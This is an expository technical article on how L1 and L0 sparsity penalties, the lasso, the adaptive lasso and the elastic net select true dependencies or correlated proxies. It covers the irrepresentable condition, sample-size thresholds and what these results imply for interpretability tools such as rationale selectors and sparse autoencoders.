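# When sparsity penalties find the inputs a model uses, and when they find correlated stand-ins

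## Sparsity penalties and what counts as a true dependency

Interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. A network may read thousands of words and compute millions of internal quantities, too many for anyone to inspect. Researchers often push the network, or a simpler description of it, to rely on only a few of them, hoping that those few are the ones that matter. Statisticians do something similar in linear regression when they try to pick the few variables that drive an outcome from a long list of candidates. Correlation is the main obstacle there, because when two variables rise and fall together, either can replace the other with almost no loss of accuracy.

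### The penalty and the support

A sparsity penalty is a term in the training objective that makes it more expensive to use more things:

objective = loss + λ × penalty

The loss measures prediction error, and the number λ sets how heavily training weighs the penalty against that error. The L0 penalty counts the non-zero weights, and the L1 penalty adds up their absolute values. For the weights 3, 0 and −0.5, L0 is 2 and L1 is 3.5.

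L0 expresses the goal more directly than L1, but it works badly with gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the objective. Changing a weight from 3 to 2.9 leaves the number of nonzero weights the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), explains that the derivative of L0 is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. L1 falls slightly whenever a weight moves towards zero, so researchers often use it instead of L0.

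Linear regression with an L1 penalty goes by the name of the lasso. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, writes it as the search for the coefficients β that minimise

½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

Here y contains the outcomes, and each column of X contains the values of one variable. The support is the set of variables whose fitted coefficients are non-zero.

An L1 penalty can set coefficients to exactly zero. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) gives the solution for uncorrelated variables, which moves each ordinary least-squares coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero if it gets there. With a shift of 0.5, coefficients of 2.0 and 0.3 become 1.5 and 0. Ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, divides them all by the same factor instead, so none of them reaches zero. Whether L1 keeps an uncorrelated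 variable depends on that variable's own relation to the outcome, but when variables are correlated, it also depends on which others are in the model.

### A proxy in a beer review

Beer reviews are a standard test bed for methods that select words. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, gathered about 1.6 million of them from BeerAdvocate, where reviewers write free text and score a beer's feel, look, smell and taste, as well as the beer overall. One reviewer of a Californian ale praised its aroma of plum and raisin and its brown-sugar flavour, and gave it 4.5 for smell and 4 for taste. Such agreement is typical, as *Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents* (Antognini, Musat and Faltings, 2019) reports an average correlation of 71.8% between pairs of the four sensory scores, and a maximum of 73.4%.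 Since there are six pairs, every pair, including smell and taste, must have a correlation of at least about 64%.

Suppose a model predicts the smell score from the text of a review. The score reflects the sentences about aroma. But a reviewer who calls the flavour delicious probably liked the smell too, so the sentences about taste also predict the smell score fairly well. If a sparsity penalty keeps words from the taste sentences instead of the aroma sentences, those words are a proxy, meaning a variable selected because it correlates with a true dependency, even though the output does not depend on it.

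*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes one way a model can come to select a correlated stand-in, using the appearance score for beers as its example. A beer from a reputable brand tends to both taste and look good, so comments on taste carry information about the appearance score, even though annotators judge appearance only from the comments about it. When the possible selections are ranked by prediction loss, the right words do at least as well as the stand-in, and the stand-in does better than irrelevant words. A model that starts out selecting irrelevant words can therefore lower its loss by moving towards either the right words or the stand-in.

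### What interpretability methods make sparse

**Attention weights.** Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of numbers for each. Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head scores the available tokens, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and mixes information from those tokens in these proportions. A non-zero weight is called an attention edge because it lets information pass from one token to another. The usual conversion formula, softmax, gives every available token a weight above zero, so an ordinary head has an edge to each of them. Sparse attention sets most weights to exactly zero.

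A rationale is the part of an input that a selector passes to a predictor, which receives only that part. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced this design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* and tested it on the beer reviews. Their selector marks each word 1 (keep) or 0 (drop), and the predictor estimates the score from the kept words. The training loss is the prediction error plus an L0 penalty, which is proportional to the number of words kept, and a penalty for each switch between keeping and dropping. These penalties favor short rationales made of phrases. Since a keep-or-drop choice has no useful gradient, they sample selections and make those with lower loss more probable. They also expected the correlated scores to cause problems, so they trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the scores were less correlated.

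**Dictionary features.** A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally for a given input, and the activations at one layer form a vector. Single entries of that vector are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activation space that the model itself uses to represent something. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model has more features than its activation vector has entries, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular.

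A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull them apart. Its encoder turns the activation vector h into a longer vector z that is mostly zeros. Its decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum of directions, one for each entry of z. Each entry, together with its direction, is a latent. In the basic version, training minimises the average over a large body of text of

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D is the decoder. Designers usually fix the length of the decoder's directions at one. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues point out, training could shrink the entries of z and lengthen the directions to compensate, which lowers the penalty without making anything sparser. Another version drops the L1 term and keeps only the k largest entries. Transcoders follow a similar recipe but predict a layer's output from its input.

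Latents and the directions a model uses need separate names, although the literature often calls both "features". The objective above rewards reconstructing h and has no term for what the rest of the network does with h, so a latent may match a direction the model uses or may only help reconstruct h.

### Three questions with different answers

An input is a true dependency of an output if changing that input, with the others held fixed, changes the output. Which inputs qualify therefore depends on which output is meant, and interpretability papers often shift between three. The first is the label, whose true dependencies are the variables that determine the outcome in the world. The second is the output of a finished model, whose true dependencies are the inputs that particular network uses, whether or not they are the right ones. The third is the output of a model trained under a sparsity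 penalty, which is a new model and may not work like the one that training without the penalty would have produced.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) distinguish the inputs a model uses from the inputs that determine the label. They took real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and defined an artificial drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. Then they trained a lasso to predict the response. Ranking the genes by how much the lasso used them described the lasso correctly, but it recovered fewer of the 40 than a ranking that spread credit over correlated genes.

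The same separation appears without noise when two inputs are duplicates. Suppose two thermometers in one tank have readings, x₁ and x₂, that always agree. A controller sets the heater using only x₁, and in suitable units the heater setting, which is the label, is y = x₁. A dense model trained to predict y from both readings may give each a weight of ½, while a sparse model may keep only x₂. The table gives the change in each output when a reading goes up by one.

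| Output | Raise x₁ only | Raise x₂ only | Raise both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, y = x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dense model, ½x₁ + ½x₂ | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Sparse model, x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The support {x₂} is wrong as an answer about the heater, since x₂ is a proxy. It is also an inaccurate account of the dense model, because the sparse model leaves out one of the dense model's two true dependencies and doubles the weight of the other. It is exactly right for the sparse model, which uses only x₂.

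Zou and Hastie prove that when two inputs are identical, any strictly convex penalty, such as the squared penalty in ridge regression, gives them equal coefficients. Apart from some shrinkage, this is the dense model in the table. They also prove that L1 allows many solutions. Weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.7 and 0.3 have the same total size and make the same predictions, so they score the same. L0 favors using only one input but penalizes either choice equally. Even when inputs are only highly correlated, Zou and Hastie note that the lasso tends to select just one from the group, and which one is largely arbitrary.

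### Intervention as the test

Changing one input while holding the rest fixed is an intervention, which differs from observing the input's value. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index (BMI). Changing a person's BMI in the data therefore cannot alter the model's output, but learning their BMI does alter what one should expect the output to be, because BMI is correlated with waist circumference. Chen and colleagues then computed interventional and observational versions of Shapley values, which use a method from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs. BMI received no credit in the interventional version but some in the observational version.

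The interventional answer is the useful one for someone who has to deal with the model. In a second test, the same researchers trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by both kinds of Shapley value, and set the top-ranked inputs to their average values one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. The model hardly used some of the inputs that ranked high observationally.

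Researchers disagree about which version should be the default. The two coincide only when the inputs are mutually independent, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, call the observational version a misconception. Aas, Jullum and Løland favour it for risk management, objecting that interventions evaluate a model on inputs that never occur in the data. Two thermometers with different readings would be an example. The objection has some force for neural networks, whose behaviour on bizarre inputs may reveal little about how they ordinarily work, and it is a reason to choose replacement values carefully. Observation still cannot replace intervention, because the three outputs in the table can be told apart only in the two columns where the readings disagree,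 and those cases arise when one thermometer breaks.

Intervention has limits too. If a model outputs 1 whenever either of two words appears, deleting one word from a review that contains both doesn't change the output, even though the model responds to each. Showing that an input doesn't matter therefore requires varying it under many settings of the other inputs. Intervening on a model also doesn't show what the label depends on. That requires intervening in the world or constructing the label artificially so that its causes are known, as Chen and colleagues did with their 40 genes.

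It also does not determine which of several equally good models training will produce. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if two strongly correlated inputs have equal effects and symmetric causal roles, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, so no ranking of the pair can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### Why accurate prediction is not enough

Accurate predictions don't show which thermometer a sparse model uses, so the interventions are still necessary. As the last column of the table shows, all three outputs move together as long as the readings agree. A model that uses the wrong thermometer would therefore get a perfect score on a fresh test set from the same tank.

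Tibshirani proves that all lasso solutions for the same data and the same λ give identical fitted values, even when they use different variables. In one example with five observations and ten variables, one algorithm returned a solution using variables 1 to 4, and another returned a solution using only variables 1 to 3. Prediction error on those data therefore cannot show whether variable 4 matters. If the variables come from a continuous distribution, the solution is unique with probability one, so such ties arise mainly with discrete variables, such as whether a word occurs in a text. But a unique solution can still include the wrong variable. For example, if the readings of two thermometers differ only by a tiny random error, the lasso may keep the wrong thermometer.

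Lasso theory also gives conditions under which the support is correct. The central one, the irrepresentable condition, limits how well the used variables can predict an unused one. These theorems concern linear models, in which the outcome is a weighted sum of variables from a fixed list, plus noise. Some results are slightly more general. Tibshirani's uniqueness result, for example, holds for many losses besides squared error, but the model inside the loss is still the linear Xβ.

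Few interpretability methods fit that description. A sparse linear model that imitates a network has a fixed list of variables, but the network is usually not linear. A rationale selector picks different words in each review. A transformer computes its attention weights from the same tokens it is weighting. An SAE learns its dictionary during training, so there is no fixed X for a condition to apply to. In these settings the lasso results are an analogy. They suggest where proxies are likely to turn up, but they guarantee nothing without a theorem for the specific method.

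## When the lasso selects the right variables

Lasso theory assumes that the label y equals Xβ plus noise, with most entries of β zero. The variables with non-zero entries are the label's true dependencies, and together they form the true support S. In the mid-2000s, several researchers in signal processing and statistics asked when the lasso's fitted support equals S. They reached almost the same answer, most of which follows from a few lines of algebra.

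### What every lasso solution satisfies

Let b stand for any candidate coefficients and β for the true ones. Dividing the squared error by the number of observations n keeps λ comparable between small and large data sets, so the lasso now minimises

(1/2n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖₁

Assume that every variable has mean zero and variance one. The residual y − Xb is the part of the outcome that b leaves unexplained, and the covariance of variable j with the residual is

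r_j = (1/n) X_jᵀ(y − Xb)

This number is also the rate at which the error term falls as b_j rises. The penalty charges λ for each unit of coefficient, so at a solution the gain and the charge have to balance:

- If b_j is not zero, then r_j = λ·sign(b_j). With a larger r_j, a bigger coefficient would pay for itself, and with a smaller one it would pay to shrink the coefficient.
- If b_j is zero, then |r_j| ≤ λ. Moving b_j away from zero would cost λ per unit and gain no more than that.

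Since the objective is convex, any b that meets these conditions for every variable is a solution. Hussami and Tibshirani (2013), in *A Component Lasso*, put both into one equation, XᵀXb − Xᵀy + λ·sign(b) = 0, in which sign(b_j) may take any value from −1 to 1 when b_j is zero. (Their λ is n times as large, because they do not divide by n.)

Under these conditions, each selected variable still has covariance λ with the residual. The lasso therefore leaves some of the true signal unexplained, and it may select an unused variable that correlates with this leftover signal.

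### Deriving the irrepresentable condition

We leave out the noise for now, so y = Xβ, and write C = XᵀX/n for the covariance matrix of the variables. The conditions above determine when the lasso can have a solution with the right support and signs.

For the variables in S, the covariance with the residual must equal λ times the sign of the coefficient:

C_SS(β_S − b_S) = λ sign(β_S)

Here C_SS contains the covariances among the used variables, and sign(β_S) is a list of +1s and −1s. Solving for the fitted coefficients gives

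b_S = β_S − λ C_SS⁻¹ sign(β_S)

The last term is the shrinkage. Now take an unused variable j, and let C_jS be the row of its covariances with the used variables. Its covariance with the residual is

C_jS(β_S − b_S) = λ C_jS C_SS⁻¹ sign(β_S)

For b_j to stay at zero, the absolute value of this must not exceed λ. Both sides contain λ, so it cancels, and what remains is the irrepresentable condition:

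|C_jS C_SS⁻¹ sign(β_S)| < 1 for every unused variable j

Without noise, a value of exactly 1 would do. With noise there has to be some room to spare.

The row C_jS C_SS⁻¹ contains the coefficients from regressing x_j on the used variables. The condition multiplies each of these by the sign of the matching true coefficient and adds them up. Adding one unit of x_j to the model adds λ to the penalty, but it lets the used variables' coefficients shrink, which reduces the penalty by λ times the sum. If the sum is above 1, the swap lowers the total penalty.

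J.-J. Fuchs, who worked on signal processing, developed the condition for data without noise, so *Sharp Support Recovery from Noisy Random Measurements by ℓ1 minimization* (Dossal, Chabanol and colleagues, 2011) calls it the "irrepresentable (or Fuchs) condition". *Just Relax* (Tropp, 2006) extended Fuchs's approach to noisy signals with a stricter version that ignores the signs. In statistics, Meinshausen and Bühlmann reached the same condition in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (2006) and called it "neighborhood stability". They were trying to find which variables in a large set are directly associated. The usual name comes from *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006), which proved that the condition is almost necessary as well as sufficient. *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* (Wainwright, 2006) gave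 the exact conditions with the noise terms included and calculated how many observations the lasso needs.

### A proxy that no penalty removes

Zhao and Yu give an example with three variables, the smallest number for which the condition can fail. Two independent variables, x₁ and x₂, determine the outcome. The third has no influence on it but is a noisy sum of the other two:

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e

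where e is independent noise. All of these have variance one. An overall beer rating would be a variable like x₃ if drinkers formed it by roughly adding up their impressions of taste and smell.

Let the true coefficients be β = (2, 3, 0). Regressing x₃ on x₁ and x₂ gives coefficients of ⅔ and ⅔. Because β₁ and β₂ are both positive, these add up to 4/3, which is greater than 1, so the condition fails.

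To see what the lasso does instead, suppose there is unlimited data, so that chance correlations and noise average out. Up to a constant, the objective becomes

½(b − β)ᵀC(b − β) + λ‖b‖₁

where the rows of C are (1, 0, ⅔), (0, 1, ⅔) and (⅔, ⅔, 1). For λ below 2/3 the solution is

b = (2 − 3λ, 3 − 3λ, 3λ)

The difference b − β is 3λ times (−1, −1, 1), and multiplying it by C gives −λ in every row. Each variable therefore has covariance λ with the residual, as the optimality conditions require for positive coefficients.

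The coefficient of x₁ reaches zero at λ = 2/3. Between λ = 2/3 and λ = 7/3, the solution is (0, 1.4 − 0.6λ, 2.4 − 0.6λ). The coefficient of x₂ reaches zero at λ = 7/3, and from there to λ = 10/3 only the proxy is left, with coefficient 10/3 − λ.

| λ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
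| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The lasso includes the proxy, x₃, at every λ above zero that leaves any variable in the model. If we start from the true coefficients, raise the coefficient on x₃ by t and lower each of the other two by ⅔t, the penalty falls by λt/3. The fit gets worse only because of the noise e in x₃, which adds t²/18 to the error term. However small λ is, the penalty falls by more than the error rises when t is small enough.

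More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount. A heavier penalty makes the selection worse, because it removes the true dependencies first. Someone who raised λ until only one variable remained would be left with x₃. Zhao and Yu saw the same pattern in a simulation with 1,000 observations. As they reduced the penalty from its maximum, x₃ entered the model first, and its coefficient never returned to zero.

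If one sign changes, so that β = (−2, 3, 0), the correlations among the variables stay the same, but the sum becomes −⅔ + ⅔ = 0 and the condition holds. The solution is (−2 + λ, 3 − λ, 0) until x₁ drops out at λ = 2, and the proxy x₃ does not enter at any λ. Replacing some of x₂ with x₃ would now require a larger negative coefficient on x₁, so it would not reduce the penalty. The correlations among the variables therefore do not determine on their own whether a variable becomes a proxy.

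An L0 penalty does better on the first version of the example, but only when the penalty is small. It adds a fixed λ for each variable in the model instead of adding up coefficients, which avoids the exchange described above. The pair x₁ and x₂ gives the lowest total as long as λ is below about 0.94. Between 0.94 and 5.56, the best model has only one variable, so it can't be correct for an outcome that depends on two. That variable is x₃, because it predicts the outcome better than either x₁ or x₂ does alone.

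### In what sense the condition is necessary

Zhao and Yu first consider a fixed set of variables and a growing number of observations. If the condition holds with some margin, a suitable choice of λ makes the probability of getting every sign right approach one exponentially fast. Zero counts as a sign, so getting every sign right also means getting the support right. If the condition fails, the probability that some λ gives the right signs stays away from one, even if the analyst picks λ after looking at the data. The "almost" in their claim refers to the borderline case where the sum approaches 1 as the data grow.

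Zhao and Yu prove that the condition is still sufficient when the number of variables grows with the data, but they report difficulty showing that it is necessary. Meinshausen and Bühlmann study the same case with normally distributed variables. They show that if the sum exceeds 1 for some unused variable, and λ is chosen as in their main theorem, the probability that the lasso avoids all false variables tends to zero.

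These results describe what happens as the sample size grows, but the condition also predicts success in modest samples. Zhao and Yu generated 100 sets of 32 variables, with five that mattered in each set and 100 observations per set. For every set, they simulated the outcome 1,000 times with fresh noise and checked whether any λ gave the right signs. Some λ almost always did when the largest sum was below about 0.8, but hardly any run succeeded when it was above 1.3.

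Tropp's version adds up the absolute values of the regression coefficients. Its exact recovery coefficient is 1 minus the largest such sum over the unused variables. If this is positive, the lasso can recover the support whatever the signs are. In the three-variable example it is 1 − 4/3 = −1/3, both for β = (2, 3, 0), where the lasso fails, and for β = (−2, 3, 0), where it succeeds. So a negative value doesn't prove that the lasso fails in a particular case, but Tropp proves that some outcome built from the same used variables will make it fail at small λ.

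The lasso needs this condition to find the right variables, but some other methods don't. In the example, ordinary least squares would identify them. With 1,000 observations and noise of variance one, its standard error for the coefficient of x₃ is just under 0.1, so that estimate would be close to zero, while the other two would be close to 2 and 3. Zhao and Yu point out that, given enough data, dropping small least-squares coefficients selects the right variables, as does comparing all possible subsets. But least squares doesn't work when there are more variables than observations, and the number of subsets soon becomes too large to search. Zhao and Yu attribute the lasso's failure to its shrinkage, because the lasso uses the proxy to make up for coefficients that the penalty has made too small.

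### How much correlation is too much

If there is only one true dependency, the sum is that variable's correlation with the unused one, so the condition holds unless the correlation is perfect. Two thermometers that differ by a tiny random error barely satisfy it, so noise can still make the lasso keep the wrong one. An unused variable can break the condition only if it combines information from at least two true dependencies, as x₃ does.

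Checking the condition directly requires knowing S, which is what the analyst is trying to find. Coherence gives a cruder test that doesn't need it. The coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different columns of X, which for centred variables is the largest absolute correlation. If k variables are used, the absolute regression coefficients of any unused variable add up to at most

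kμ / (1 − (k − 1)μ)

This is below 1 exactly when

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

The bound requires all correlations to be below 1/3 when there are two true dependencies, and below 1/19, or about 0.05, when there are ten. Tropp applies the bound to dictionaries, which are matrices whose columns can far outnumber their rows, and it is relevant to sparse autoencoders in the same form. One of Tropp's examples has 32,768 columns in 256 dimensions with coherence 1/16, so the bound allows up to eight used columns.

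Many problems violate the coherence bound but satisfy the irrepresentable condition. In a hypothetical regression on the four beer scores, every pair has their average correlation, about 0.72, and three of the scores matter. At that correlation, the coherence bound guarantees recovery only when one variable is used. But if the three used scores have coefficients of the same sign, the sum for the unused score is 3 × 0.72 / (1 + 2 × 0.72) ≈ 0.89, below the condition's limit of 1, and with mixed signs it is smaller. The condition holds because the three used scores are also correlated with each other, so each adds little to the others in predicting the fourth.

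Zhao and Yu prove that the condition holds whenever every pair of variables has the same positive correlation. It also holds when the variables are ordered and the correlation between two of them shrinks by a constant factor with each step that separates them, as in some time series. Meinshausen and Bühlmann add a case based on a graph in which a line joins every two variables that remain associated once all the others are known. If the lines form no loops, the condition holds.

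Dossal and colleagues call coherence bounds "overly pessimistic", which is fair for the beer scores. But the bound can't be improved as a guarantee for all possible data. Zhao and Yu show that the sum is exactly 1 when all pairs have correlation −1/(2k − 1) and the true coefficients are all positive.

Without a convenient structure, the condition becomes rare as the number of variables grows. Zhao and Yu drew random covariance matrices, each equivalent to the sample covariance of p observations of p independent variables. When the model used one variable in eight, the condition held for all 1,000 matrices at p = 8, for 43% at p = 128 and for 19.5% at p = 256. When it used one in four, the condition held for 72.7% at p = 8, for 4.3% at p = 64 and for none at p = 256. Real data are not random matrices, so these percentages are a poor guide to any particular data set, but they do show that the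 condition can fail simply because the model uses many variables.

### Signals too small to survive the penalty

Keeping the unused variables out is only half of support recovery. The used variables also have to stay in. In the derivation, the fitted coefficients were β_S − λ C_SS⁻¹ sign(β_S), so each true coefficient must be larger than its own shrinkage:

|β_i| > λ |(C_SS⁻¹ sign(β_S))_i|

If the used variables are uncorrelated, the right-hand side is λ. Correlation can raise it a great deal. For example, if two used variables have correlation 0.9 and coefficients of opposite sign, their effects largely cancel, and each coefficient must exceed 10λ in magnitude for the lasso to keep the variable. If the signs are the same, about 0.53λ is enough.

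A smaller λ would let the lasso find weaker dependencies, but λ must be large enough to exclude the unused variables. In a finite sample, each unused variable has some chance covariance with the noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ and k of the p variables are used, the largest of these covariances is about σ√(2 ln(p − k)/n). To keep all the unused variables at zero, λ times the margin in the irrepresentable condition has to exceed this value. With σ = 1, 1,000 observations and 1,000 variables, ten of them used, the largest covariance is about 0.12. If the largest sum in the condition is 0.8, the margin is 0.2 and λ must be about 0.6. Even moderate correlation therefore raises the size a true dependency needs for the lasso to find it.

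Published guarantees include a minimum coefficient size for this reason. When kμ is at most 1/3 and the noise is small enough, Tropp's theorem shows that the lasso keeps every variable whose least-squares coefficient, fitted on the true support, is above 1.5λ. For random independent columns, Dossal and colleagues require the smallest true coefficient to be at least 5.5λ.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the lasso on a simulated network of 1,000 variables with 1,747 direct links. The links were modest in strength, with a correlation of 0.245 between linked variables after accounting for all the others. From 600 observations, with a λ chosen to make false connections unlikely, the lasso found 1,109 of the links and added only two false ones, but it missed more than a third of the true links.

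### How many observations it takes

Variables that are independent in the population are still slightly correlated in any finite sample, and with enough unused variables, one of them will resemble a combination of the used ones by chance. Wainwright worked out when this stops being a problem for independent, normally distributed variables.

The core of the argument is short. For a given unused variable, the sum in the irrepresentable condition, computed from the sample, is approximately normal with mean zero and variance k/(n − k − 1). The largest of m independent standard normal numbers is roughly √(2 log m). Among the p − k unused variables, the largest sum is therefore about

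√(2k log(p − k) / (n − k − 1))

and this is below 1 when

n > 2k log(p − k) + k + 1

When ten of 1,000 variables matter, the threshold is about 149 observations. When ten of a million matter, it is still only about 287, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Increasing the number of variables that matter from 10 to 50 among 1,000 raises the threshold much more, to about 737.

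Wainwright proves that as problems grow, the probability of recovering the support tends to one above this threshold, provided that λ shrinks at a suitable rate and the true coefficients are not too small. Below the threshold, the probability tends to zero for any λ. In simulations with 128, 256 and 512 variables, the success rate rose steeply from zero around the predicted point, and more steeply for larger problems. Dossal and colleagues show that when the number of used variables clearly exceeds n/(2 log p), the lasso fails for most signals even without noise in the outcome.

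The lasso needs more data when variables are correlated. In Wainwright's theorem for correlated variables, the number of observations that suffices grows with one over the square of the margin. Shrinking the margin from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the leading term by at least 100. This number is an upper bound, so the lasso may need fewer observations.

### Three ways to fail

The lasso can get the support wrong because of correlated variables, weak signals or too few samples. These causes produce different errors and need different remedies.

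| Failure | Typical error | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated variables | Proxies enter and may push out true dependencies | Not if the condition fails in the population |
| Weak signals | True dependencies are missing | Only if λ falls as the data grow |
| Too few samples | Variables with chance correlations enter | Yes |

Repeating the analysis on fresh data helps tell the first and last of these apart. A variable that entered through a chance correlation will usually disappear in a new sample, and a different one may take its place, while a proxy like x₃ is selected again every time. Repeated selection is therefore evidence against a chance correlation, but it isn't evidence that the outcome depends on that variable.

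In the theorems, λ can shrink as the data grow, so ever smaller effects become detectable. But an analyst who chooses λ to get a list short enough to read has no reason to lower it when more data arrive. If λ stays fixed, the lasso will keep missing weak dependencies however large the data set becomes.

### Good prediction needs much less

None of these conditions is required for predicting well. Without noise, this follows from the objective itself. The solution b scores at least as well as the true β, which has no prediction error and pays a penalty of λ‖β‖₁. Hence

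(b − β)ᵀC(b − β) ≤ 2λ‖β‖₁

The left-hand side is the average squared prediction error. The inequality holds for any covariance matrix, even one with duplicate variables, so correlations between variables don't stop the error from going to zero as λ does.

In the three-variable example with β = (2, 3, 0), the actual error for small λ is 3λ². At λ = 0.1 this is 0.03, compared with unpredictable noise of variance 1. The model's predictions are therefore almost as accurate as possible, even though it contains a proxy.

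Estimating the coefficients is harder than predicting but easier than finding the exact support. Meinshausen and Yu (2009), in *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data*, prove that the lasso's coefficients can converge to the true ones even when the irrepresentable condition fails. Their result requires that small groups of variables are not too close to being linearly dependent. With a fixed number of variables, it is enough that none is an exact linear combination of the others, which is true of x₁, x₂ and x₃. In favourable cases the squared error in the coefficients is of order σ²k log(p)/n, close to the error achievable if the right variables were known in advance.

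Meinshausen and Yu conclude that the lasso then selects all the important variables along with some false ones, whose coefficients are small. In the example, the coefficient of x₃ is 3λ, which approaches zero as λ shrinks but is never exactly zero. The support is the set of variables with nonzero coefficients, so it doesn't distinguish a coefficient of 0.03 from one of 3. The adaptive lasso uses the sizes of the coefficients in a second fit, while knockoffs use artificial control variables to limit false selections.

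The λ that predicts best can be too small to select the right variables. The usual way to choose λ is cross-validation, which tries several values and keeps the one that predicts held-out data best. Meinshausen and Bühlmann studied the value that cross-validation estimates, the λ with the lowest expected prediction error, in a very easy case. All the variables were independent except for one correlated pair, and given one member of the pair, the task was to identify the other. As the number of variables grew with the sample size, the probability of selecting the wrong set tended to one. The irrepresentable condition holds in this case, and a larger λ would have selected the right set. But a larger λ also shrinks the coefficient of the correct variable, which hurts prediction, so the λ that predicts best is small enough to let in noise variables.

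## Corrections for correlated variables and guarantees for networks

When the irrepresentable condition fails, the lasso can keep a proxy at every λ, but the proxy's coefficient is small if λ is small enough. Two corrections use coefficient size to distinguish proxies from the inputs the model uses. Others perturb the data or add decoy variables, then check whether the lasso still selects the same inputs.

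### Thresholding and reweighting

The simplest fix is to run the lasso and delete every variable whose coefficient is below a cutoff. In the three-variable example with β = (2, 3, 0), the lasso at λ = 0.1 gives (1.7, 2.7, 0.3), so any cutoff between 0.3 and 1.7 leaves only x₁ and x₂. Meinshausen and Yu prove that this procedure finds the right signs as the data grow, even where the irrepresentable condition fails. The result holds only if small groups of variables are far enough from linear dependence and the true nonzero coefficients are well above the cutoff, which is proportional to σ√(log p/n). A higher cutoff deletes variables the model depends on weakly, but the theorem covers only sparser models if the cutoff is lowered.

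They illustrate this with a signal made of two sine waves of nearly equal frequency. The frequency halfway between them is a proxy for both, and the lasso includes it at every positive penalty, even without noise. Used alone, it generally fits the signal better than either true frequency does. At a well-chosen λ, its coefficient is much smaller than those of the true frequencies, so a cutoff on coefficient size removes it if the noise is low enough.

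The adaptive lasso uses a first fit to give each variable its own penalty. Zou (2006), in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, introduced it partly because the ordinary lasso shrinks large coefficients too much. If β̂ is the first estimate, the second fit minimises

(1/2n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ Σ w_j|b_j|, with w_j = 1/|β̂_j|

(A more general version raises |β̂_j| to some power.) The penalty is light on variables with large first estimates and very heavy on those with estimates near zero.

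Suppose least squares on 1,000 observations gives (2, 3, 0.1) in the example, where 0.1 is a typical chance error for the proxy. The weights are then ½, ⅓ and 10. Adding one unit of x₃ still lets the other two coefficients shrink by ⅔ each, but this now saves only (⅔ × ½ + ⅔ × ⅓)λ = 5λ/9, and it costs 10λ. In the ordinary lasso the same exchange saved 4λ/3 and cost λ, which is why the proxy got in. With unlimited data for the second fit, the solution is

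b = (2 − λ/2, 3 − λ/3, 0)

until x₁ drops out at λ = 4, and the proxy does not enter at any λ. The first estimate doesn't even have to be good, since with the other two weights unchanged, anything below 1.8 for x₃ keeps it out.

Zou proves that the adaptive lasso has the "oracle" property, meaning that with enough data it performs as well as if the analyst had known the true model in advance. But the first fit has to put the variables in roughly the right order. With more variables than observations, least squares has no unique solution, and the analyst may have to start from a lasso fit instead. In the example, this works if the first λ is below 1/3, a threshold the analyst can't identify without knowing the true model. At 1/3 the lasso gives (1, 2, 1), so the proxy has the same coefficient as x₁, and above 1/3 neither thresholding nor reweighting can return x₁ and x₂ alone.

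### The elastic net keeps groups together

The elastic net adds a squared penalty to the L1 penalty, so the total charge is λ₁‖b‖₁ + (λ₂/2)‖b‖². For every selected variable, the covariance with the residual must now equal λ₁ sign(b_j) + λ₂b_j. If two selected variables have coefficients of the same sign, subtracting one condition from the other gives

b_i − b_j = (r_i − r_j)/λ₂

For two variables with correlation ρ, the difference r_i − r_j is at most √(2(1 − ρ)) times the typical size of the residual. Near-duplicates therefore get nearly equal coefficients, and Zou and Hastie say that strongly correlated variables tend to enter or leave the model together. Zhou (2013), in *On grouping effect of elastic net*, shows that their bound on the difference between coefficients also holds when the coefficients have opposite signs. The squared term also allows the model to select more variables than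 there are observations, which the lasso cannot do.

Grouping helps avoid dropping a true dependency in favor of its near-duplicate. It doesn't help identify which of the two the outcome depends on, and in the three-variable example it makes the result worse. The table gives the solutions with unlimited data, using the weights above for the adaptive lasso.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|
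| True coefficients | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.1 | 1.70 | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| Adaptive lasso, λ = 0.1 | 1.95 | 2.97 | 0 |
| Elastic net, λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.96 | 1.11 |

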